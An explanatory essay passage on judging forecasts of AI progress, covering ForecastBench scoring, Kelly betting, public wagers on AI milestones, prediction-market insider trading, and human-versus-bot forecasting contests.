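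A forecaster can also earn a good Peer score by copying the crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than most of the individual forecasts. Metaculus often hides the crowd forecast at the start of tournament questions to prevent this.

Forecasters are harder to compare when they have answered different questions. ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs to compare AI systems with human forecasters, keeps adding new questions. Some come from prediction markets, where people trade bets on events, and the rest come from datasets such as economic statistics. According to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, plain Brier scores no longer gave a fair comparison once forecasters were answering different sets of questions, so the institute now adjusts the scores for question difficulty.

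For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. If the market price was 30% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.49. A forecaster who said 40% has a Brier score of 0.36 and an adjusted score of −0.13, which is good. If the market price was 90% and the event happened, a forecaster who said 80% has a lower Brier score, 0.04, but an adjusted score of +0.03, which is slightly poor. Database questions have no market price, so the institute uses a statistical model that estimates one number for each forecaster's ability and one for each question's difficulty, choosing the numbers that together best fit the scores.

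*The copier line*, an analysis of ForecastBench's published code, reports that the program adds a constant of about 0.077 to the adjusted market scores. An AI system that repeated the market price would have an adjusted score of zero and a final market score of about 0.077. AI systems on the tournament leaderboard receive the market price, so this is the score to beat. The superforecasters scored 0.060 on market questions. The overall score is the simple average of the market and database scores, so the superforecasters' 57 settled market questions count as much as their 521 database questions.

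ForecastBench (2025) scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the crowd's current forecast, so early scores on these questions measure agreement with the crowd. Someone who said 60% when the crowd said 30% would get a provisional score of 0.09, however good her reasons. If the event then happened, her score would be 0.16 and the crowd's 0.49.

Few people can tell from a Brier score how good a forecaster is. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, superforecasters led with 0.086 and the best AI systems had 0.103, but a lay reader would struggle to tell whether that gap is large. The institute now converts the scores to a Brier Index, on which, according to Epoch AI, 100% is perfect, 50% is an uninformed guess and 0% is as wrong as possible. The index is easier to read, but the conversion does not correct for how difficult the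 questions were.

Good Judgment objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that the comparison between people and machines is extrapolated, because the superforecasters answered one fixed set of questions in mid-2024 and today's AI systems answer entirely different ones. The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' work. If market prices were less accurate in 2024 than they are now, the superforecasters had an easier standard to beat, and the adjustment would credit them with skill that came from weaker markets. Giving both groups the same new questions on the same day would remove the problem, but it would mean paying the superforecasters again.

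## Betting money on AI forecasts

A bettor who is wrong loses money, so she has a reason not to overstate her confidence, whereas a forecaster who scores badly on a public website loses little except her place in the rankings. A bettor also needs an opponent, and the two must first agree on what counts as winning. If they publish the terms, neither can quietly forget the result. Wired made this last point in a 2002 article on Long Bets, a project that records public wagers about the distant future. People tend to remember only the few predictions that came true, because those are the ones forecasters want credit for.

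### How much to stake

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what share of her money a bettor should stake if she wants it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a model passes 80% on benchmark B. It costs 40 cents, and a bettor with $300 gives the event a 60% chance. If she stakes a fraction f of her money at a price of c, winning multiplies her money by 1 − f + f/c and losing multiplies it by 1 − f. These multipliers compound from bet to bet, so she wants the highest expected logarithm, where p is her probability:

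p ln(1 − f + f/c) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

The maximum is at f = (p − c)/(1 − c), which here is 0.2/0.6, or a third. She spends $100 on 250 contracts. If a model passes, she ends up with $450, and if none does, she has $200 left. The table compares this with other stakes:

| Share staked | Money if a model passes | Money if none does | Expected log growth if the true chance is 60% | Expected log growth if it is 40% |
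|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sixth | × 1.25 | × 0.83 | 0.061 | −0.020 |
| One third (Kelly) | × 1.5 | × 0.67 | 0.081 | −0.081 |
| Five sixths | × 2.25 | × 0.17 | −0.230 | −0.751 |
| Everything | × 2.5 | × 0 | −∞ | −∞ |

Five sixths is the Kelly stake for someone who thinks the event is 90% likely. A bettor who thinks it is 60% likely but stakes that much should expect her money to shrink over many bets. Staking everything gives the highest average payout, but it ruins her the first time she loses. Cautious bettors often stake half the Kelly amount, which keeps three quarters of the growth and avoids three quarters of the loss they would take at the full stake if the market price was right.

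Under the Kelly rule, the two multipliers simplify to p/c and (1 − p)/(1 − c). The logarithm of the first is ln p − ln c, which is her log score minus the log score of someone who forecast the market price. The logarithm of her money rises by 0.405 if a model passes and falls by 0.405 if none does, so its expected growth is 0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405, or 0.081. This equals her expected log-score advantage over the price. Over twenty such bets, her money grows fivefold if she wins twelve, but she loses four fifths of it if she wins only eight.

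### Three public bets

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records one of the best-documented bets on AI, between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. They bet on whether, in any year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, would be able to win gold at it. Christiano gave this 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. They staked what Christiano called epistemic credit instead of money. Yudkowsky would earn 1 bit if it happened, and Christiano would earn an eighth of a bit if it didn't. These amounts are differences in base-2 log score: log₂(0.16/0.08) is 1, and log₂(0.92/0.84) is about 0.13.

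In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had earned 35 of the 42 points, enough for gold. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the statement on his blog. Christiano later confirmed that the answer was Yes.

In December 2024, Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Three of the tasks are producing Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries. AI can fail only two of the ten, so Brundage can win only if it does at least one of these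 three. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

At these odds, Brundage breaks even on average if his probability of winning is 20,000/22,000, or 91%. Marcus gains on average if it is lower, so he could sensibly have accepted whether he thought Brundage's chance was 5% or 85%. Both men warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The 91% is also a doubtful measure of Brundage's belief, because both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins. The result decides only which charities benefit, so losing costs each of them less than it seems.

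The oldest of the three bets is *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), a $20,000 wager for charity on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet that one will, against the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each interview the computer and three people by text, for two hours each. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or beat that of at least two of the people.

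These strict rules have kept the bet open despite several claims that a machine had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil rejected the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed, although accepting it would have helped his case, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims. Rao (2026), in *AI has passed the Turing test*, reports that two language models convinced people they were human. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes continuing disagreement about whether such models have passed. Only a test under the bet's rules counts, and the last one is due in 2029.

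### How much one result proves

An observer who trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally before the Olympiad should now favour Yudkowsky by 2 to 1 under Bayes' rule, because he gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did. If no AI had won gold, she should have favoured Christiano by only 1.1 to 1. Christiano explained in the comments that they would get the same ratios by betting their credibility according to the Kelly rule. If each started with $1,000, they would trade at 12 cents for a contract paying $1 if an AI won gold, and Christiano would risk $333 to win $45. The gold medal would have left Yudkowsky with $1,333 and Christiano with $667.

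This assumes that the two forecasts followed from their authors' general views about AI. A commenter, who would have updated by a factor of more like 1.05, objected that neither man had put much effort into the question. Christiano largely agreed, saying that the bet compared a few hours of thinking by each of them, whereas people want to know whose model of AI is right. But he had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%.

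The 2025 contest also happened to suit AI. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), five of the six problems were of easy or medium difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. AI solved those five and failed the sixth, which was exceptionally hard. Christiano had warned in 2022 that at least one of the four contests was fairly likely to be easy, and that this possibility accounted for most of AI's chance of gold. He had given AI only a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem in any of those years, and the 2025 result was consistent with that forecast.

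Even if the forecasts had followed directly from the two views, one bet of this kind would be weak evidence. If the true chance was 16%, Yudkowsky could expect to gain only 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. An observer would need about 80 independent bets like it before she could expect to favour him by 16 to 1 (4 bits). Two people who said 20% and 80% would need only three or four bets. But Christiano and Yudkowsky had looked for other disagreements they could settle in time and found none they could state clearly.

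People may also lose bets through carelessness as well as wrong forecasts. Two people bet at even odds on slow AI progress, and one of them later wrote on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* that they would very likely lose. He blamed timelines that were too long and a lack of careful thought.

### Market prices as probabilities

Suppose a prediction market contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 40 cents. If traders with enough money think the event has a 60% chance, they buy until the price rises. People therefore read a price of 40 cents as a 40% chance. If every trader followed the Kelly rule, the price would be the average of their beliefs, weighted by how much money each had. Traders who had been right would gain money and so have more influence on later prices.

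When few people trade, one trader can move the price a long way. A reader of Christiano's post said he had bet Manifold's Olympiad market down from 58% to 40%. Two forecasts of the same bet can also differ widely. Forecasters gave Kurzweil's side 85% on Metaculus, in Barnett's *By 2029 will a computer have passed the Turing test* (2020), and 60% on Manifold, in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*. Both figures come from 2025 copies of the pages. The Manifold market had seen little trading. Its question also differs slightly, because it pays out only if the Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, announces that Kurzweil has won.

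Trading fees leave small pricing errors in place. If the fee is 2 cents, a trader who thinks an event has a 41% chance of happening has no reason to buy a $1 contract on it at 40 cents.

Delay matters more for AI because many of the questions take years to settle. At 4% interest, a contract that pays $1 if a 90% likely event happens four years from now is worth 0.9/1.04⁴, or about 77 cents, today. A reader who read that price as a probability would be 13 points too low. The price can also be slightly too high. A contract that pays $1 if the event doesn't happen is worth only 8.5 cents today, so a trader who puts the probability at 90% would bet against the event only if the Yes contract sold for more than 91 cents. If every trader put it at 90%, none would gain by correcting a price between 77 and 91 cents.

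A site can narrow this gap by paying interest on the money it holds. The trader who pushed down the Olympiad price complained that the bet would tie up his play money for years. A reply listed possible remedies, including loans against long-term bets and separate markets on what the price would be in a few months.

### Disputes over who won

The Olympiad bet had two deadlines. Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's version required an AI built before the contest. On Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a trader argued that a newer model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them. Another replied that the model had to exist before the contest it was tested on. The market's rules left the decision to Christiano and Yudkowsky, and Christiano said he would judge by the 2025 contest alone.

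A comment on Manifold, evidently by Christiano, shows how many details the original bet had left open. The AI would have four and a half hours for each day's problems, as contestants do, and would get no partial credit. A company couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. He would have given 10% instead of 8% if AI companies had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year. If Yudkowsky claimed victory on those terms, Christiano wrote, they hadn't been predicting the same event. An AI won gold under the stricter deadline, so the dispute didn't matter.

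Naming a neutral judge is safer when money is at stake. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes another Olympiad bet, in which Zvi agreed to decide the outcome if the two sides couldn't. A panel will judge Marcus and Brundage's bet, with broad discretion that it will need to interpret phrases such as "Pulitzer-caliber". Marcus and Brundage have already softened their mathematics task after a mathematician raised concerns about it.

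Precise terms can create a different problem by leaving out relevant events. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus (a different Marcus) staked $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. A crash counts only if at least two of three revenue figures, for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business, fall below set limits. Share prices aren't criteria, so AI shares could collapse without it counting as a crash.

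### Trading on inside knowledge

An employee who knows when her company will release a model can beat any outside forecaster. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, quoting Wired, reports that OpenAI fired someone for using its confidential information in connection with prediction markets. OpenAI didn't disclose the trades, so outsiders don't know whether they were about a model release.

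In other cases, the evidence is suspicious timing. The Information reported that four accounts on the prediction market Polymarket made over $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), analysts found 13 new accounts that had staked more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its browser. Neither report shows that the account holders were insiders, and when enough people bet, some will win by luck.

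The largest alleged insider-trading case at an AI company involves bets on search rankings rather than AI releases. AP's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026) describes charges against an engineer accused of betting on Google's list of the year's top searches before the company published it. Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports that his lawyers asked the court in September to dismiss the charges.

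Insider trading can be useful to people who only read the price, because it moves the price towards the truth. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted insiders for this reason. But other traders lose money to the insiders. Suppose a trader believes a release has a 40% chance, but one buyer in ten knows that it is coming. The contracts she sells are worth 0.1 × $1 + 0.9 × $0.40, or 46 cents, on average, so she loses money if she sells at 41 cents. If she and others like her stop trading, the market becomes thinner and its price less reliable on questions where no one has inside knowledge. An employee who can delay a launch could also bet on the delay and then cause it. AP reports that Polymarket has since rewritten its rules to bar people who may hold confidential information or could influence the outcome.

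### Bets on catastrophe

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they're right. Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem when discussing a bet on economic growth. As Christiano sketched it, he would win if automation pushed growth above 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Yudkowsky expected the world to end before that could happen, so he would win once the end seemed too near for four such years to come first. Christiano found it unsatisfying that the bet would pay Yudkowsky only right before the end, and on somewhat arbitrary conditions.

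One proposed remedy is to pay the pessimist now and have her repay the money with interest if the world survives. Suppose an optimist gives her $100 today and she will owe him R dollars in ten years. If she gives catastrophe a probability of p and could otherwise borrow or save at 4%, she breaks even when

R = 100 × 1.04¹⁰/(1 − p).

If she puts the probability of catastrophe at 50%, she would agree to repay up to $296. An optimist who puts it at 5% would accept any repayment above $156. They could settle on $200, and she could use the money during the period when she thinks it is most likely to be worth something.

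In effect, this is an unsecured loan at about 7% a year. The optimist has to trust that she will still be able and willing to pay in ten years. If he asks her to set the money aside as security, she can't spend it and gains nothing from being paid early. She may also be accepting simply because her bank charges more than 7%. When the probability of catastrophe is small, the interest rate affects the break-even repayment much more than her belief does. A 1% chance of catastrophe raises it from $148.02 to $149.52, about as much as raising the interest rate from 4% to 4.1%.

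The scheme also cannot produce a fair record of who was right. The optimist wins whenever anyone survives to check the result, so a list of settled bets would show the pessimists losing every time, even if they had been right to give catastrophe a 50% chance.

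## Judging whether a track record shows skill

A forecaster with a good average score may be skilled or lucky, or may have kept only the forecasts that came true. A reader can usually find out which by asking six things about the record:

- Did the forecaster publish each forecast, with a date, before anyone knew the outcome?
- Did she attach a probability to it?
- Does the record include every forecast she made?
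- Who decided whether each one came true?
- Which rule or rival does the comparison use, and did the rival answer the same questions?
- How many independent outcomes does the record contain?

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the true chance of an event is 50%, and two forecasters say 50% and 65%. The second forecaster's Brier score will be better than the first's by 0.13 if the event happens and worse by 0.17 if it doesn't. On average her score is worse by 0.15², or about 0.02, but the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.15, so luck matters far more than skill on any one question.

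Averaging over n questions divides the standard deviation by √n. By the usual convention, a gap counts as statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 of these reduced standard deviations (standard errors), because two equally good forecasters would differ by that much only 5% of the time. To reach that standard with a gap of 0.02, the forecasters need

n = (1.96 × 0.15/0.02)² ≈ 216 questions.

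Even then, the test has only a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because the measured gap will fall below 0.02 by chance half the time. For an 80% chance (80% power), 1.96 becomes 2.80 and n rises to about 440.

These figures assume that both people answer the same questions, so hard questions worsen both scores. Suppose instead that they answer different questions, and that each is calibrated and always says 80% or 20%. Each person's score on a question is then 0.04 four times in five and 0.64 otherwise, with a standard deviation of 0.24. Each would have to answer about 1,100 questions for a gap of 0.02 between their average scores to be statistically significant. Adjusting the scores for difficulty can reduce that number, but only as far as the adjustment is accurate.

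### Outcomes that share a cause

The sum also assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is rarely true of questions about AI. Suppose an optimist and a sceptic forecast the best scores on forty benchmarks. If one company releases an unusually strong model in December, the optimist will do better on most of the forty, although she was right about only one thing.

If the score differences on any two questions have a correlation of r, then n questions carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 40 questions with a correlation of 0.2, that is 40/8.8, or about 4.5. Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps, because the figure can never exceed 1/r, which here is 5. Spreading the 40 questions over unrelated topics helps much more. In ten unrelated groups of four, with a correlation of 0.2 only inside each group, they would carry as much information as 25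 independent questions.

The number of forecasts is an even worse guide than the number of questions, because all forecasts on the same question are judged against a single outcome. Metaculus once analysed 10,497 forecasts about AI by 2,052 people, but they covered only 64 yes/no questions.

### Records that people notice because they are good

If 1,000 people each predict ten coin tosses, about one of them will get all ten right, since the chance is 1 in 1,024. Anyone who hears only about that person will think she is skilled.

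A perfect record can still be luck even when some people in the crowd are skilled. Suppose ten of the 1,000 can predict events correctly 80% of the time and the other 990 are guessing. On average, 1.07 of the skilled people and 0.97 of the guessers will get ten out of ten, so a perfect record is almost as likely to belong to a guesser. Ten new events would separate them, because a guesser has only one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right again.

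Stories of trading profits need the same discount. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a developer behind the AI forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That multiplies the stake by about 55,000, which someone betting at fair prices has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of doing. His bets are evidence of skill, but much weaker evidence than the size of the profit suggests, because this was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history and attracted attention for being extreme. If 500,000 people had each bet $35 as boldly as possible at fair prices, about nine could have ended up with as much.

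A large leaderboard creates the same difficulty. *The copier line* compared 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI systems, with the market prices on the same questions. It found 442 significantly less accurate than the price and, after a correction for running so many tests, none significantly more accurate. Without the correction, two were significantly more accurate: the superforecasters' median and a system from the company Cassi AI. But about 90 sets were not clearly worse than the price, and if none of them had a real advantage, luck alone would have made about two look significantly better.

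These two deserve an uncorrected test, according to the analysis, because other people had named them weeks earlier. That reasoning is convincing for the superforecasters, who entered as the human standard before anyone saw a score, but less so for Cassi, which attracted attention because it already had a high score, presumably on many of the same questions.

### Hit rates without probabilities

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, is more open about its record than most commentary. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, and the following edition grades them. Its authors say they never edit a prediction after publication, and they give a reason for every verdict. Of the 69 predictions they made from 2018 to 2025, they count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That is a hit rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half a hit.

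Neither figure shows how good the predictions were, because the predictions carried no probabilities. Getting 33 out of 69 right would be excellent calibration if the authors had given each prediction about a 50% chance, but terrible if they had given each one 90%. The figures also lack a standard for comparison. The authors say a coin toss is the wrong one because most of their predictions were of unlikely events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, which is fair but doesn't establish the right one. If a well-informed outsider would have given each prediction a 20% chance, she would have expected about 14 hits, and 33 would be remarkable. If she would have given each one 50%, she would have expected 34 or 35, and the authors would have shown no special insight.

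The authors also grade their own predictions, as the *AI 2027* team did with its scenario. The 13 partial hits give them the most room for judgement. The hit rate would be 67% if all 13 counted as hits and 48% if they all counted as misses. In the latest round, the authors graded two of the ten predictions as hits, five as partial hits and three as misses. They tell readers to be suspicious of the partial hits. They have not excused a prediction from 2018, when they expected access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms to become an explicit part of the US–China trade war within a year. It took longer, and they still count the prediction as a miss.

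The authors conclude that they predict companies and products better than deals and governments, because they scored 75% on industry and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. These differences mean little, because industry had only ten predictions and the other two topics had four each. Someone who is right half the time will get at most one of four predictions right 31% of the time. The breakdown by topic also leaves out two of the 59 predictions graded by then, which is too few to matter here, but it is worth checking whether a breakdown covers every graded prediction.

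Prediction markets advertise hit rates as well. After the US midterm elections of November 2026, Polymarket claimed that its markets had correctly called 98.4% of races the day before the vote. Most congressional seats are safe for one party, so anyone who follows politics would get most of them right. The Straits Times' *Most winnings on Polymarket midterm bets went to top 1% of bettors* describes an outside comparison by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group, which found that Polymarket and Kalshi together picked the winner in 91% of Senate races and 95% of House races, about the same as an average of six election models. Kalshi said its Brier score was substantially better than those of most of the models. A Brier score is a better measure than a hit rate because it uses the probabilities, but Kalshi did the analysis itself.

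### How far luck moves a score

Metaculus' 64 AI questions are too few for a firm verdict on the crowd's skill. The crowd's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.207, and a version that gave more weight to people with good records scored 0.182. A critic had called the crowd's performance on AI "near chance". Metaculus replied that one figure behind this claim, a score of 0.237, came from a small subset of the questions.

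Metaculus ran a simulation to find out how much luck could matter. It treated the crowd's average forecast on each question as the true probability, drew random outcomes from those probabilities, scored the crowd on them and repeated this many times. The simulated crowd was perfectly calibrated by construction, yet it scored worse than 0.207 in nearly a quarter of the runs. A good forecaster can't score much better than that on uncertain questions.

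The simulation shows that a score of 0.207 is compatible with perfect calibration, and Metaculus claims no more than that. It can't show that the crowd was well calibrated, because many slightly miscalibrated crowds would also score about 0.207.

Metaculus also compares its forecasts with those of a forecaster who always says 50% and scores 0.25, but that score is too easy to beat. According to Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on its main site resolve as No. If the AI questions followed that pattern, someone who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21 without knowing anything about AI. The crowd's 0.207 would be barely better than that, but the weighted version's 0.182 would still be clearly better.

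### Professionals against bots

Since 2024, Metaculus has run contests between its professional forecasters and bots. It picks the professionals for their excellent records and clear explanations. The bots are AI systems that research and answer questions without human help. The result depends on the head-to-head score, which for a yes/no question is 100 × ln(b/h), where b and h are the probabilities that the bot team and the human team gave to the actual outcome. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

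| Contest | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | roughly −6.5 to 6 |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. A single contest of 93 questions was enough to detect a gap that large. Metaculus put the chance of equally good teams producing it at 1 in 100,000.

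The latest results are much closer. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat the team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, with a p-value of 0.935. If the teams were equally good, they would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points. The interval in the table, which is calculated from that error, allows for a real advantage of around 6 points for either team, so the result doesn't prove that they are equally good.

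The spring contest gives a more precise estimate. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the professionals' true advantage were 1.25 points, detecting it with 80% power would take about 1,660 questions. At 99 questions per contest, that is about 17 contests, and the bots would have changed completely by then.

The choice of measure matters when a contest is this close. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions. If each question had been a coin toss between the teams, a split that uneven would have happened in about one contest in a hundred. But the bots often won their questions by larger margins, so the average scores were nearly level. Someone who chose between these measures after seeing the results could report either a clear human win or a near tie. Metaculus had already settled on the average score in earlier contests, so that is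 the measure to use.

Metaculus chose the ten best bots by their scores on questions the professionals hadn't answered, then compared the bot team with the professionals on the 99 questions both had answered. Choosing the bots by their scores on those 99 would have favored lucky ones. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the result applies only to the best bots.

The humans do better when forecasters are ranked individually. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, and in summer four did. With hundreds of bots and only ten people, a bot would probably finish first if only luck mattered, so the people at the top probably have real skill. The bots may catch up as a team because their errors differ and partly cancel out, while the professionals can read each other's forecasts and may share more errors.

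In September 2026 a bot won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, an open contest, and other bots came second and fifth. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. The Hindustan Times points out that the human entrants were not necessarily the best in the world, and Astral Codex Ten says a cup has only about fifty questions. Two humans and two AIs from the spring cup's top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer cup. With hundreds of entrants, four repeats would be very unlikely by chance alone, so the ranking reflects some skill, but also a lot of luck. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen, likens such results to exhibition matches but still concludes that AI forecasters are now close to human performance.

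### The dispute over ForecastBench

The strongest claim for AI forecasters is in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026). Several AI systems had scores that were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters'. The p-value was 0.41 for the best system, Cassi's, and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets. The institute thinks these questions test human-like judgement better than its dataset questions do, because they often concern novel, one-off events, whereas AI is very good at looking up data series and working out base rates.

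The institute cautioned that its comparison with human forecasts from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, and that the results were more consistent with AI and humans forecasting equally well than with AI being ahead.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that these weaknesses undermine the claim. The superforecasters had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally work in teams, and experiments have found that teams beat individuals. Some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, were really data questions. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute's confirmation that there is "no overlap" between the two groups' questions.

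The small size of the human sample supports Good Judgment. *The copier line* reports that, on market questions, the superforecasters' median beat the price by 0.0173 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220. The intervals around those figures imply a standard error of about 0.012 for the gap between them, more than twice the gap. The human figure is based on only 57 settled questions, while some AI systems have answered up to 3,076. The superforecasters' 521 dataset results also represent fewer than 521 independent outcomes. A round contains only 250 dataset questions, each with up to eight dates, so many of the results must concern the same data series.

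The scores already adjust for how well the market did on each question, which weakens the objection about different questions. The same analysis also corrected for whether the superforecasters had an unusually helpful mix of certain and uncertain questions, and this moved their score by only 0.0006. Markets may still have been easier to beat in 2024.

Good Judgment also suspects the AI systems of copying market prices. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Seeing prices clearly helps, since the models that the institute runs itself scored 51.5 on its index without the price, hardly better than uninformed guessing, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9. But the superforecasters saw prices too, and Cassi's system apparently beat the price. Unless that lead was luck, the system did more than copy.

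Good Judgment's own evidence is more limited. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI did about as well as the market. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while the market-implied probability was in the low 90s, and the Federal Reserve did cut rates. But the Federal Reserve makes only about eight rate decisions a year, and Good Judgment picked this example after the outcome was known. A forecast of 100% also gets the best possible score whenever the event happens, even if 93% was the more sensible forecast.

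Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus' professionals had led the bots "by a large margin" in every contest. That was true of the results available in July, but not of the spring results, which Wilson (2026) published in September in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*.

### What a fair comparison needs

Hatch asks for the same questions, the same starting time, the same access to information, the same scoring rules and enough questions. Metaculus' spring contest comes closer to this than ForecastBench does:

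| | ForecastBench, July 2026 | Metaculus, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Same questions for people and AI | No | Yes |
| When they forecast | People in July 2024, AI in later rounds | Within the same three days, with bots in the last hour and a half |
| How the people worked | 39 superforecasters, largely alone | Ten professionals who could see each other's forecasts and comment |
| Protection against copying | None, since everyone saw a market price | Bots could not see the professionals' forecasts |
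| Settled questions for the people | 57 market questions and 521 dataset results | 99 |

Metaculus' contest doesn't settle the dispute. Hatch stresses that its professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, and 99 questions are too few to detect a small difference. The bots also had slightly more recent news, and some benefited from the way forecasts were entered. When the answer had to be a whole number, these bots put all their probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without any better forecasting. People had to draw their curves on a screen and couldn't do the same, so Metaculus changed the format of those questions.

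A fair test of parity also needs a margin within which a gap counts as equal. The organisers have to set it in advance, because anyone who has seen the interval can choose a margin that fits. Suppose they had decided that two teams are level if their true scores differ by less than 5 points, which means giving the outcome about 5% more or less probability. The whole spring interval lies within that margin, so the spring contest would have shown parity. The summer contest would not have, because part of its interval lies outside the margin, even though the measured gap was smaller. Without a margin, almost any two teams will be "statistically indistinguishable" in a contest with very few questions.

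The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The new round would answer the objection about old forecasts, but Good Judgment says that another round like the last would only produce forecasts that go out of date again. It wants forecasters to work in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives, on questions that decision-makers have chosen. That would test the service Good Judgment sells. Organisers could reasonably also test individuals who forecast once, since the two tests would measure different things.

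Either result would apply only to the kinds of question in the test. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, takes it as established that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional questions. It also reports that about a year earlier the institute tried conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash, and the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. The institute is now preparing a new test for conditional questions.

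## What scored forecasts of AI progress show

Researchers have collected forecasts of AI progress since at least 2016, and enough have reached their target dates to be compared with what happened. Most of the questions settled so far are about AI systems' test scores, because those are easy to check within a year or two, and fewer are about AI's effects on jobs, companies or public opinion.

### Early surveys and contests

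In Katja Grace's 2016 survey, AI researchers estimated the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. By Asterisk's count, six of the median estimates had proved too early and six too late by 2023. The researchers correctly expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023.

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with the same wording and mostly new respondents, and the answers were much less accurate. Nine milestones happened earlier than the median answer, and eight of those fell outside the respondents' 90% ranges. Three of the nine had already happened before the survey. For example, a poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey and met five more, which respondents had expected to take four to ten years.

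The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so anyone grading the answers in 2023 could find milestones that had arrived early but none that were late. Even so, more arrived early than the researchers expected. Eight of the 32 milestones had arrived, whereas about three would have if each had had a 10% chance of arriving so soon.

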